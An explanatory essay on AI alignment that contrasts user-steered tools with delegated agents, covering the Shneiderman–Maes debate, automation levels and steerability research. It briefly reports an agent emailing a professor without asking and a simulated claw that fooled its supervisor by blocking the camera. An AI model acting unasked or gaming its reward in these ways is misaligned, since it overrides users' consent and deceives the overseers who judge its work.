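# Steerable instruments and delegated agents as two strategies for AI alignment

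## What separates a steerable instrument from a delegated agent

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its user intends without harming anyone else. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) describes the goal as intended outcomes without undesirable side effects. One approach is for the user to steer the work in detail, through controls whose effects they can see and undo. The other is to give the system a goal and rely on it to pursue that goal as the user meant it. No established school divides the field this way. The distinction draws on arguments from human-computer interaction, the study of automation in cockpits and control rooms, and AI safety, which have mostly used different terms for it.

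The manager of a small theatre could make a poster in a layout program with a built-in image model. She drags the title to the top, masks the lower half to show where the model may paint, and types "empty stage, one red chair". If the chair comes out too big, she can undo it, shrink the mask and try again, and she exports the file only when she likes the result. Or she could ask an agent with access to the theatre's files and print shop account for "a poster that sells tickets". The agent chooses the image, wording and typeface, and orders two hundred copies. If the poster advertises "last few seats" for a half-empty house, the agent has met one plausible reading of the goal but misled the public. In the layout program, the poster would include that claim only if the manager typed it herself.

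A *steerable instrument* is an AI system whose user makes the consequential choices through fine-grained controls and sees the effect of each choice before committing to it. A *delegated agent* is an AI system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps towards it. A choice is *consequential* when the difference between the alternatives matters to the user or to others. The choice of the words "last few seats" is consequential, while hardly any of the image model's choices of pixel colour inside the mask are.

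### Direct manipulation and the two gulfs

The instrument side has its roots in a style of interface that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman named *direct manipulation*. Dragging a file onto a picture of a bin is direct manipulation; typing a delete command followed by the file's name is not. Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, builds the style from three principles:

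1. The objects and actions of interest stay visible all the time.
2. The user moves things or presses labelled buttons instead of composing commands in a complex syntax.
3. Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effect on the object shows at once.

Ben Shneiderman argues that reversibility reduces users' anxiety. He favored direct manipulation over software agents and defended that position in a 1997 debate with the agent researcher Pattie Maes.

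Few programs satisfy all three principles. In *Instrumental Interaction*, Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay (2024) compare three ways to enlarge a piece of text. With a menu and a dialog box, the user clicks the text, finds the command, types a number and presses OK, and only the first click touches the text. With a slider in a side panel, the text grows as the slider moves. With a handle on the text's corner, the user just pulls, though she is still pulling the handle and not the text. Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay conclude that designers should accept an intermediary and make it a good one. An instrument in their sense stands between the user and the object of interest, as a pen does between hand and paper, and turns the user's movements into commands on that object.

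Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, attribute the feeling of directness to the mental effort an interface saves. People spend that effort bridging two gulfs. The *gulf of execution* is the gap between what a person wants and what the system accepts as input. The *gulf of evaluation* is the gap between what the system displays and the person's judgement of whether the goal has been met. For example, an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but sees only the current level, has to compare readings in her head. A dial that shows the rate removes that work.

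A user who types a goal, such as "a poster that sells tickets", barely has to translate her thought into commands, so the gulf of execution seems to disappear. But the system then has to fill in whatever the goal leaves open, and the user has to check a result she did not make. In an example from Terry and colleagues, "Write me a TODO app" leaves open the programming language, the platform and the features. Terry and colleagues add a *process gulf*, between the user's intentions and the system's way of working. Image models that start from random noise work very differently from a person drawing, so a user who wants to control the process needs tools that translate between the two. Agents can have such tools too. *SPEAR: Five Principles for Interactive Human-Agent Alignment* (2026) proposes that a flight-booking agent display its assumptions about price, timing and airport before it commits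 to anything.

### Levels of automation

Engineers who automate vehicles and plants have long had a scale for how much a machine does alone. It dates back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their manipulators. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) sets out the scale's ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it suggests a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single course of action. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a set time, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 8 it reports only on request, at level 9 only if its own program determines that it should, and at level 10 it ignores the person. A cockpit system that recommends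 a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground is at level 4. One that takes the controls when the pilot fails to act is between levels 5 and 8, depending on how long it waits and what it reports.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the machine's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A system can have a high level of automation for one function and a low level for another.

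Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a single scale from human control to computer autonomy because it implies that more automation always means less control. He proposes separate axes for control and automation and places the best designs high on both, including surgical robots that let surgeons cut more precisely in hard-to-reach places. The poster example supports his view, at least for that kind of task, because the manager still decides everything she cares about even when an image model paints half the sheet. The amount of work a machine does is therefore a poor guide to whether its user is steering it.

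### Three questions in place of two labels

A steerable instrument differs from a delegated agent in who makes the consequential choices, how finely the user can express those choices, and whether the effect is visible before it is final. Each of these differences is a matter of degree.

On *who chooses*, definitions of delegation differ over how much is transferred. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as transferring the authority to execute a task, while *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also includes responsibility and accountability. Users seem to want to delegate some of these without the others. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, from travel booking to emotional support. In their written answers, respondents often favoured letting the agent carry out much of a task while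 a person kept oversight or the final say. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that delegation is a configuration of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority, which a yes-or-no label cannot describe.

How finely a person can steer an instrument depends on the task as much as on the controls. Hutchins and colleagues compare a piano with a violin. The piano is more direct for playing a middle C, since one key does it, while the violin is more direct for vibrato and slight changes of pitch, because the player's hand is on the string. More controls are not always better. Hutchins and colleagues also describe interfaces that demand too many decisions at the wrong level and feel clumsy once the novelty has worn off.

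The best evidence on *visible before final* comes from a small experiment. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing it first. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for this task and no higher than 2.85 for any other. All 20 complained that the agent had sent the email without asking, though most thought the email was adequate or good. One wanted a check even after explicitly telling the agent to send. Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for cases where the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent did it unasked.

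High stakes alone did not produce a strong wish for approval. In the highest-stakes task, the agent chose which version of an assignment to submit, yet the wish for approval was only 2.40, presumably because the student could check the file before handing it in. The email differed from that task in several ways, including its social side, so the experiment cannot isolate irreversibility as the cause. Twenty students at one university also provide weak evidence about users in general.

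### Hard cases

A thermostat is a steerable instrument in every respect except that it has no AI. It runs all night with nobody watching, as a delegated agent might, but the householder makes the one consequential choice, the temperature. The control is coarse but precise enough for the purpose, and a bad setting is easy to reverse. Shneiderman makes a similar point about a car's ignition, where turning the key sets off complex algorithms in the engine computer but the driver's action stays the same.

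Fine control sometimes requires symbols instead of pointing. With a spreadsheet formula, the user types an expression in a formal syntax, which violates the second principle of direct manipulation, and a thousand cells change. But she is still steering, because she chose the exact rule, sees every result and can undo all the changes. Hutchins and colleagues concede that direct manipulation handles variables and repetition badly, and that a script is probably the best way to do a repetitive job.

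Whether an autopilot is a steerable instrument or a delegated agent depends on the function. The pilot sets the heading and altitude, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. But aviation researchers have documented cases where a mode changes and the aircraft does something correct that nobody in the cockpit expected. Shneiderman cites pilots who disengage their autopilots as evidence that users avoid unpredictable systems, but this evidence is weak because pilots leave so much routine flying to the autopilot.

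A chatbot that only writes text does well on visibility, since nothing happens until the user copies the words somewhere. Holden Karnofsky's "tool AI", which displays the best action and leaves acting to people, relies on the same property. But the chatbot can do badly on who chooses. If a tenant asks for a letter of complaint to a landlord, the chatbot selects the grievances, the tone and the demand, and a tenant who sends the letter unchanged has made one choice out of perhaps a dozen.

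The *coding agent that asks approval for every command* is the most misleading of the five. It sits at level 5 of the automation scale, and because nothing runs without her consent, the user may feel fully in charge. But a yes or a no carries at most one bit of information, while placing a title at one of a thousand positions on a poster carries about ten. The approval button lets her block a command but not specify what she wants instead. The consequential choices also don't correspond to individual commands. Forty harmless-looking steps can add up to a database design that she was never asked about. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the general point that keeping the final choice over an AI-made artifact does not by itself establish control over the action it implements.

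Asking users to approve every command also makes them more likely to stop paying attention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the user's role, from operator to observer, and lists user disengagement and meaningless approvals as an open problem for the approver's role. Approval is still useful, and it would have spared the students in the OpenClaw experiment their regret. But to steer the agent, the user needs to be able to edit the command or, better, see and change the libraries and coding style the agent plans to use before it writes anything.

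### Why a prompt can serve either strategy

Johnson and Roberts wrote in *Direct manipulation* that direct manipulation encourages users to think of a machine as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant or a coworker. Their piece is part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early commercial computer with a graphical interface. They may well be right about the psychology, but the interface alone doesn't show who is steering, because users can type both "a poster that sells tickets" and "move the date to the bottom left, set it in 24 point, change nothing else" into the same text box. The vaguer the instruction, the more discretion the agent has, as *Babysitting AI Agents* notes.

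Whether a precise instruction steers the system also depends on what the system does with it. If a user asks a model to move the date on a poster and nothing else changes, the instruction has worked as a control. If the model redraws the whole poster, the user has only made another request. Hutchins and colleagues allowed in 1985 that an interface made of objects that respond to the user's actions can use words instead of pictures, provided the user can operate on what the system has just produced.

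### Understanding, correction and supervision

Steerability concerns how far a user can get a model to produce the outputs it is capable of, and researchers have defined it formally. It is easily confused with interpretability and corrigibility. *Interpretability* is the study of how a system arrives at its behaviour. A driver can steer a car without understanding the engine, and a researcher may understand a circuit inside a neural network without being able to change it usefully. *Corrigibility* is a system's acceptance of correction, including being switched off. At the observer level of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user's only means of intervening is an emergency off switch, so the user can stop the agent if the switch works but cannot steer it.

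Tallinn and Ngo address the same subject from the perspective of AI safety in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*. They distinguish tools, which perform specific tasks through interfaces fixed in advance, from fully autonomous systems, which pursue their own goals indefinitely. They place *supervised delegation* between the two. An aligned delegate tries to do only what its principal intends, within the tasks the principal assigns, and has no lasting goals outside them. It would not do the theatre an unrequested favour or stop the manager from choosing a bad poster. Tallinn and Ngo count both limits as advantages because they keep delegation distinct from full autonomy. They are also wary of any design that lets an AI act when its principal has explicitly told it not to, a position close to corrigibility, though they accept that a delegate may refuse an illegal or unethical order.

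They do not expect general systems to remain tools, because a fixed interface cannot cover the range of tasks such systems could perform, and a job like running a company involves too many decisions for anyone to specify them all. This argument applies to the most capable systems and the longest tasks, not to the poster.

Tallinn and Ngo define *delegation* as handing over a task and *supervision* as monitoring and evaluating what the delegate does with it. When the manager steers by dragging a title, she changes the poster she is working on. If she instead supervises an agent and marks its poster as misleading, developers can use her verdict to train later versions of the agent, but the two hundred copies are already on the walls. Supervision also depends on what the supervisor can see. They recall an experiment in which a person rewarded a simulated robot claw for grasping a ball. The system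 learned to earn the reward by holding the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to grasp the ball.

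## The debate between Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes, prominent advocates of the two strategies, debated each other at two conferences. Shneiderman headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland. Maes directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Lab and had co-founded Firefly, a company whose website recommended entertainment. They debated at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference in January and again in March at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both debates.

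Maes used "software agent" to mean a program that tracks its user's habits and preferences, acts without waiting for a command, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as the user's interests change. Most of the agents she described recommended things or issued reminders, and none could take on an open-ended task.

### Shneiderman's case for visible control

Shneiderman called responsibility the central issue. His argument went roughly like this:

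1. People feel in control when they can see what a system offers, predict what an action will do, and reverse it.
2. People who feel in control are willing to take responsibility for what they decide.
3. When a computer system fails, the cause is a programmer or an operator.
4. Talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" hides that person and makes the computer look like the responsible party.

So designers should build better visual controls and drop the talk of agents.

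Shneiderman's evidence was a series of videos. One showed FilmFinder, which displayed about 1,500 films as coloured dots, with the year along one axis and popularity along the other. Users dragged a slider to remove films that were too long and pressed a button to show only dramas or only action films. The display updated within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared.

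A version of the same software displayed the records of 4,700 young offenders for Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice, plotting each person's age against the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and many dots sat well above that. The chart contained yellow lines, which the developers took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found that the lines were drug busts, with young people from one county all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman said it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up at a glance.

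The yellow lines are a good example of people noticing something nobody had thought to search for, but they support the rest of the argument much less well. Shneiderman offered no evidence that officials who used the chart took more responsibility for late decisions, and a person can feel fully in control of a program and still blame it afterwards. An audience member complained that the videos were irrelevant, since Maes would gladly use the best visualisation available, and asked for examples of agents doing harm.

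Shneiderman replied that words like "smart" and "agent" lead designers to leave out important things. As an example, he said a leading AI researcher had told him that thirty years of work on automated planning had largely been wasted, because users immediately wanted to change a planning system's parameters and the designers had given them no way to do it. If the story is right, those systems failed because users couldn't steer them, regardless of what the systems were called.

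### Maes's case for delegation

Maes started from how computing had changed in twenty years:

1. A user's files used to stay where she had put them. The Web changes all the time, has no overall structure, and is impossible to visualise as a whole.
2. The typical user used to be a professional. The new one is a consumer who can't program a video recorder.
3. The number of things people use computers for, and have to keep track of, keeps growing.
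4. Human attention is limited, and when the workload gets too high, people have to delegate.

The last step isn't justified, because overloaded people can also ignore things or get better tools for sorting them, such as FilmFinder. Even if people must delegate something, it doesn't follow that they must delegate the choices they care about. Maes had a better argument, which applies even without overload and however good interfaces become. She said that if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it, because she didn't want to spend her time that way.

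Two of her examples show how differently agents can treat the user's choices. Letizia, built by her colleague Henry Lieberman, watched a user browse the Web, extracted keywords from the pages they visited, and looked ahead along the links from the current page. If the user had been reading about scuba diving, Letizia might point out diving pages a few links away, but the user decided whether to click.

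Kasbah agents bought and sold things. A student selling a U2 album could tell her agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, sell within two months, and lower the price only near the end. The agent then negotiated with buyers or their agents. Maes's group had tried Kasbah with 200 people and was preparing to offer it to 15,000 across MIT.

Kasbah is the closest of Maes's examples to a delegated agent, since it makes deals by itself, but it also takes the most exact instructions. The seller sets the price range, the deadline and the bargaining style, so the agent can only vary the price within a three-dollar range. If the seller only cares about getting a fair price for a CD, this leaves the agent hardly any consequential choices.

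### What each side gave up

Maes said that agents and direct manipulation were complementary. An agent used an application much as a person did, she argued, so the application still needed a good interface. Users also had to be able to bypass the agent, because no agent could predict every film a person might want. She proposed adding an agent to FilmFinder that would highlight promising regions of the display for people who sometimes didn't want to work the sliders. She also wanted users to understand what an agent did and to be able to take back control at any time. Shneiderman said he could have written her slide on understanding and control himself.

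Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He now distinguished the surface of a program, which has to be predictable, from the machinery "below the table", which may adapt freely provided the user can still predict what the program will do. When someone saves a file, the software determines where on the disk to put the pieces and how to compress them, but the user finds the file where she saved it. He praised Firefly's collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar tastes have liked. He also said he had searched Firefly's website for agents and found only a pleasant direct-manipulation interface. Maes answered that the agent was there, tracking preferences and making suggestions, but had no face.

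The dispute is about more than names, because recommendations don't fit Shneiderman's two levels well. Users rarely need to know which part of a disk holds a letter, but a recommender affects which films they ever hear about, which can matter. A predictable interface therefore doesn't guarantee that the user is steering the system, since the user can predict that a list will appear but has little idea what will be on it or what the system has left out.

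Maes thought she and Shneiderman disagreed partly because he worked on problems with trained users and well-organised data, while she worked on problems with casual users and the Web. This difference explains much of their disagreement, but not the part about responsibility. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents, but didn't see why the problem was specific to agents rather than to software in general. When a questioner asked Shneiderman what he still disliked about agents, given that he favoured more automation, he answered that the people who built them paid too little attention to the interface.

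### The autofocus camera

At CHI, Maes suggested that Shneiderman already used an agent of sorts, his autofocus camera. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with that camera, and most of his pictures came out blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in a small area at the centre of the frame. Wexelblat didn't know this and pointed it at the stage in general, so it focused on a poster in the background.

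In a note printed beside the transcript, Shneiderman told the story as a warning that agents don't always do what people expect. But autofocus is also a fair example of the adaptive machinery he had just allowed below the table, since the photographer points and presses and the camera works out the distance. The problem was in the interface, which didn't adequately show Wexelblat what the camera had focused on, and Shneiderman only discovered the blur when he went through the slides later. So the story supports his principle about visible feedback better than it supports his suspicion of agents.

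The example is awkward for Maes too. A blurred photo seems like the kind of minor error she was willing to accept, but this event would not happen again, so the photo could not be retaken. How serious an error is depends on whether anyone can notice and repair it in time, and a camera's designer can't know that in advance.

Shneiderman divided the responsibility among three parties: himself, for failing to instruct Wexelblat; Wexelblat, as the direct user; and the manufacturer, which might have designed the feedback badly. The blame was divided because the camera had determined something its user thought he was deciding, and this could happen without anyone calling the camera intelligent. This suggests that banning the word "agent" would achieve less than Shneiderman hoped.

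Shneiderman has since used cameras to support his side of the argument. In The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI*, he cites cellphone cameras as designs with high levels of both automation and control. A phone displays the picture before the user takes it, and she can usually tap the face she wants in focus.

### Cockpits and medical systems

Another questioner said that users are very good at making mistakes, and asked how the two positions applied to time-critical systems in medicine and aviation. Maes said she had deliberately worked on applications where an agent's mistakes matter little, such as suggesting web pages, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing.

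Shneiderman said that operators do best when they can predict what their actions will produce, and that otherwise they may switch off even a helpful system. In an emergency, he said, people can't solve problems and can only do what they have rehearsed, so designers should keep the system simple and test it thoroughly, and operators should train for every emergency.

Neither Shneiderman nor Maes really dealt with users' mistakes. If a pilot misjudges his height and pushes the nose down close to the ground, a predictable control does exactly what he asked. In a layout program he could undo the mistake, but here he has only seconds before it becomes irreversible. A system that takes over and overrides his command could save him. This is an argument for giving a machine some authority where the stakes are highest, which is where Maes had declined to put her agents.

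The machine can also be wrong. Taylor (2022), in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, recalls the Boeing crashes in which the pilots did not know how to override malfunctioning software that controlled the aircraft. (Taylor calls this software AI, but it was a conventional flight-control program.) The software was hidden from the pilots, and it broke Shneiderman's condition that users must be able to predict what hidden automation will do. In a later talk, Shneiderman listed the 737 MAX among the systems with lessons about autonomy and control. The same list includes airbags, which deploy before a driver could approve anything. An airbag is acceptable without user control because it does one narrow thing under conditions that engineers can test in advance. Whether a person or a machine should act therefore depends on how much time there is and how narrow the machine's job is, as well as on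 the stakes.

Medicine often allows more time. Shneiderman's group had built LifeLines, which showed a young offender's whole case history on one screen, with any mention of suicide risk visible in the overview. The group was adapting it for medical records with IBM. A display like that could keep a doctor from overlooking something, at least if everything fits on the screen, which Shneiderman acknowledged he was assuming.

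### Which premises have changed

Maes's restriction of agents to tasks where errors do little harm has held up worst. A Kasbah agent could do only one kind of thing, and the worst it could do within its instructions was sell a CD for $9. The OpenClaw agent that emailed a professor without asking had a far wider range of actions, and its user could not limit them with anything like a price floor. Her reason for the restriction still holds, because agents still make errors, but they no longer have the narrow range of actions that kept those errors minor.

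Shneiderman's claim that nobody could program an agent to spot the yellow lines has also weakened. A programmer no longer has to foresee the pattern, because someone can ask a language model with access to the records for anything odd in them, and its answer might well include a cluster of narcotics cases from one county on one day. But an official reading that answer would see only what the model singled out. The chart also shows all the late decisions around the cluster, and the official could ask about those instead.

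Shneiderman was wrong about conversational interfaces. In 1997 he pointed to natural-language products for databases and spreadsheets that had disappeared from the market, and said he did not expect anthropomorphic or social interfaces to be the future of computing. People now routinely talk to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He also made a narrower objection to speech, that talking uses the same short-term memory people need for solving problems. That objection doesn't depend on how well the machine understands language, and it may still be right.

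Maes's description of a vast, shifting Web and an untrained public has held up well. But people didn't have to delegate their use of the Web to agents. They mostly used search engines, which rank pages by complicated hidden methods and then display a list for the user to pick from. In the abstract of a March 2026 talk, in CHIIR's *Keynote Speakers* (2026), Shneiderman counts Google's ranking of results among the strategies that give users control over search. The ranking fits Maes's account about equally well, since it determines what most people will never see.

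Shneiderman and Maes both assumed that the software would serve the person using it. Maes described a Kasbah agent as acting on its owner's behalf, and it presumably did so in that experiment.

### Maes's later warnings

She no longer assumes this. In Masters of Scale's *What humans get (and don't get) from AI*, a 2025 podcast interview, Maes recalls that her group invented software agents to help with overload and foresaw that recommenders would trap people in their own tastes. The group advised that such systems should also tell users how unusual their tastes were and suggest unfamiliar things. Companies that depended on advertising instead had reason to give people more of whatever they were likely to click on. Maes expects the conflict of interest to be worse with AI. If she is right, a better interface between user and agent won't be enough, because even an agent that understands its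 user perfectly can partly serve someone else's interests.

Maes is still optimistic about personal automation, as she told Rogers in the January 2025 WIRED article *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* But she criticises "extremely naive" engineers who optimise agents technically and neglect how people will use them. Agents remain easy to trick, and users trust them when they shouldn't. She thinks this recklessness could bring on another AI winter, a period when interest and funding collapse. Her criticism is close to what Shneiderman said about agent builders in 1997.

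Maes seems to have changed her mind about whether agents make users dumb. In the debate she answered that objection by again using her car as an example, saying she would never learn to repair it and that this was fine as long as she could always call a mechanic. In the podcast she worries about students who delegate their homework to AI and learn nothing. The two views are compatible, since a repair only has to produce a working car, while homework is meant to teach. But users may not know which skills they will want later. Maes now argues that AI should sometimes hold back the answer and ask a question instead, which would deliberately save the user less work. MIT Media Lab's *Pattie Maes on designing AI that preserves human thinking* calls this "productive friction".

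### Shneiderman's control panels

Shneiderman has changed his position less than Maes. In *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) grants that both views have value but still calls it dangerous to start from machine autonomy. He made his most concrete proposal for language models in a keynote on 23 March 2026, summarised in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2026). The user begins with a request in ordinary language, and a compact panel of buttons, menus, checkboxes and sliders next to it shows her options she might not have thought of. She refines the result by rewording the request or changing the settings, and further panels appear to suit her needs. AI can set the defaults and make recommendations.

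The idea rests on the fact that people recognise an option more easily than they recall it. Shneiderman counts 25 built-in styles in ChatGPT that most users don't know about and so never ask for. His mock-up puts goals, styles, tones and formats on the screen and removes any hint of a human-like partner. This would probably help someone facing an empty text box. Shneiderman believes it would also lead people to take on more ambitious tasks, but he reports no test of that. Chirag Shah, who studies information seeking and corresponded with him about the talk, suggested a competition to build a search interface measurably better for learning than a blank prompt.

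His other examples were restaurant bookings, airlines, hotels and shopping, where everyone knows what the options are. Maes said in 1997 that Shneiderman favoured well-organised problems like these. A panel for "plan my mother's move into a care home" is much harder to design, because the important choices only become clear along the way. Tone and format also matter little once a system starts sending messages and spending money.

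Software that builds panels on demand might close part of that gap. *When the agent draws the screen* (Neely, 2026) describes A2UI, an open-source Google project in which an agent specifies the form, set of options or confirmation step that a task needs. The agent sends only data, never code, and the application draws the panel from its own trusted components. Maes had objected that designers can't keep adding sliders and buttons forever, but they don't have to if each control exists only while someone is using it. However, the agent decides which options appear. If the form for the care home covers price and location but omits visiting hours, the user may feel she has made every choice even though the agent made one for her.

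Shneiderman also still rejects the word "agent". He wrote to Shah that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah agreed about what computers are, but replied that AI systems, unlike hammers, change what users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn, and blur who deserves the credit. In Shah's view, this happens because companies deploy AI systems as if they had agency. His reply shifts the argument from what the systems are called to how products behave. Labelling a product a tool would not fix it if it still behaved like an assistant.

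Since 1997, other researchers have tried to combine the two approaches, beginning with Horvitz, who proposed coupling automated services with direct manipulation. Lieberman, who built Letizia, helped to organise a workshop on the same idea for language models. In the workshop proposal, *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu (2025) argue that better algorithms alone won't fix hallucinations and unpredictable output, and that interfaces must also help address them.

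Maes and Shneiderman were scheduled to debate again on 4 November 2026 in Detroit, at UIST, a conference on user interface software. UIST's *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026) announced a 90-minute keynote session, moderated by Cliff Lampe of the University of Michigan, in which the two would revisit their original arguments and discuss what AI-based interfaces now require of designers. The organisers wrote that neither side had "won", since direct manipulation remained the basis of graphical and touch interfaces, while Maes's agents became real under names such as personalisation and recommender systems. That judgement depends on counting recommenders as agents, and in 1997 Shneiderman classed Firefly, one of the first recommenders, as direct manipulation.

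## How steerability is defined and measured

Shneiderman and Maes argued about user control but had no way to measure it. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure it for generative models, which produce images or text on request. The paper defines *steerability* as how well someone with a particular goal can guide a model towards it. The usual tests of image models don't measure this, because they score samples only for realism and variety, not for whether a user wanted them. In a master's thesis from the same project, *The Steerability of Generative Models* (2025), Bentley hopes that steerable models can become "bicycles for the mind" as well as tools for automation.

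### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

The framework describes one person using one model, $m$, for one purpose:

- The *producible set* $S_m$ contains every output the model can make. It is part of a larger set $X$ of all possible outputs, such as all possible images.
- The *reward function* $r$ gives each output a value for this person and purpose. The theatre manager's reward function puts an empty stage with one red chair well above a picture of a cat.
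- The *steering function* $h(m, r)$ is the output she ends up with. It absorbs all the details of the interaction, including how many attempts she gets.

Write $r^*_X$ for the value of the best possible output and $r^*_{S_m}$ for the value of the best one the model can make. The manager gets $r(h(m,r))$, so compared with perfection she loses $r^*_X - r(h(m,r))$. Adding and subtracting $r^*_{S_m}$ splits that loss in two:

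$$r^*_X - r(h(m,r)) = \left(r^*_X - r^*_{S_m}\right) + \left(r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r))\right)$$

Neither bracket can be negative. The first is the *producibility gap*, the value she loses because the model can't make anything better. The second is the *steerability gap*, the value she loses because she can't get the model to make the best thing it can.

Suppose a perfect poster is worth 10 to her, and she can choose between a broad model and a narrow one:

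| | Broad model | Narrow model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best poster it can make | 9 | 6 |
| Poster she gets | 5 | 5.8 |
| Producibility gap | 1 | 4 |
| Steerability gap | 4 | 0.2 |
| Total loss | 5 | 4.2 |

She gets better results with the less capable model. But if she learned to close a fifth of the broad model's steerability gap, she would do equally well with either, and a professional designer might do better with the broad model from the start. A steerability gap therefore depends on both the user and the model. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that people with the same goal may steer differently, and they average across those people.

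Steerability is a poor aim by itself. A model that can make only one poster has a steerability gap of zero, because every user gets the best poster it can make. If that poster is worth 2 to the manager, her loss of 8 comes entirely from the producibility gap.

Vafa and colleagues demonstrated a milder version of this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. A number called the seed sets the random noise that the model starts from, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different image. They cut the number of available seeds from about 4.3 billion to three, two or one. With fewer seeds, users came closer to target images from the restricted model, but the model itself came less close to images made by other models. The second result is rough because they searched at most 30 combinations of prompt and seed for each image. Developers can improve a model in other ways without this trade-off.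 DALL-E 3, for example, is more sophisticated than DALL-E 2 and no harder to steer.

One weakness of the definition is that it counts an output as producible however rarely the model generates it. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares an image model before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. With up to 128 tries per prompt, the trained version solved 20 prompts, out of 398, that the original version did not. With 1,024 tries, the original solved ten of those 20, at a rate of about one image in several hundred. Solutions to those ten prompts are therefore in the original model's producible set. The framework would count a user's failure to get one as part of the steerability gap, even though a user with five attempts would reasonably say that the model can't do it.

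### Reproducing an image the model has already made

To measure the steerability gap directly, a researcher would have to know the user's reward function and find the best output in an enormous set. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by giving the user a goal:

1. They prompt a model with a random caption and keep the image it makes, $x_g$.
2. They show a user that image and ask her to reproduce it by prompting the same model.
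3. Other people rate how close she came.

The reward is now $r(x) = -d(x_g, x)$, where $d$ is the distance between two images as people judge it. The model has already made $x_g$, so the best achievable reward is 0, and the steerability gap is the distance between the target and the image the user got. Researchers had used target images before. In *ArtWhisperer* (2023), for example, players tried to match one by prompting Stable Diffusion. Taking the target from the model under test rules out the possibility that a user failed because the model couldn't make the image.

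Vafa and colleagues ran the benchmark on ten image models, including versions of DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They used 554 target images and 277 people recruited online, with five attempts at each target. The users had only text prompts, with no masks or sketches. Raters found 60% of the reproductions unsatisfactory. They would have been very satisfied with 10% and very unsatisfied with 27%. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across models, the rate ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74% for Photon-flash.

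The 60% probably overstates the problem for most everyday uses. The manager would be happy with thousands of different pictures of a red chair on an empty stage, but her benchmark score drops for every difference from one particular picture. The benchmark is a fairer test for someone who already has an exact image in mind. The 62% is limited in another way, because it compares the last attempt with the first, while a real user can keep whichever attempt she likes best. On DreamSim, an automatic similarity score designed to match human judgement, users' best attempts scored 23% higher than their first.

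Bad descriptions explain only some of the failures. Raters also judged whether each prompt better described the target or the image the model had made from it. If models drew what people asked for, a prompt would nearly always fit its own image at least as well as the target. But raters judged that 54% of first prompts and 62% of last prompts fitted the target better than the generated image. So by the fifth attempt, many users had described the image they wanted fairly well, but the model had drawn something else.

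### How much of the improvement was luck

A user who tries five prompts might get closer to the target because she has learned how the model responds, or because one of the five turned out better by chance. To separate the two, Vafa and colleagues took 100 of the users' first prompts and had GPT-4o write variations on them without seeing the target or any image the model had made. They then compared the best image from these variations with the user's best image.

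GPT-4o achieved 52% of the users' improvement with the same number of rewrites, and 87% with 20 rewrites. Vafa and colleagues treat this as an estimate of how much random variation contributes. The estimate may be too high because they asked GPT-4o for "more detailed" variations. Adding detail could help with almost any target, so some of the 52% may reflect competent prompt writing rather than luck. Either way, the users could see the target and all the results, yet they improved only about twice as much as GPT-4o did when rewriting blind the same number of times.

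### Headlines and suggested images

The language-model version of the benchmark is less convincing. Users saw a news headline and a rewritten version, and had to instruct a model to turn the first into the second. One user started with "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night" and had to reach "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". After five attempts, the user had "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character". Across five models and 118 headlines, raters were very satisfied less than a fifth of the time, and the last attempt beat the first only 47% of the time, which is about chance.

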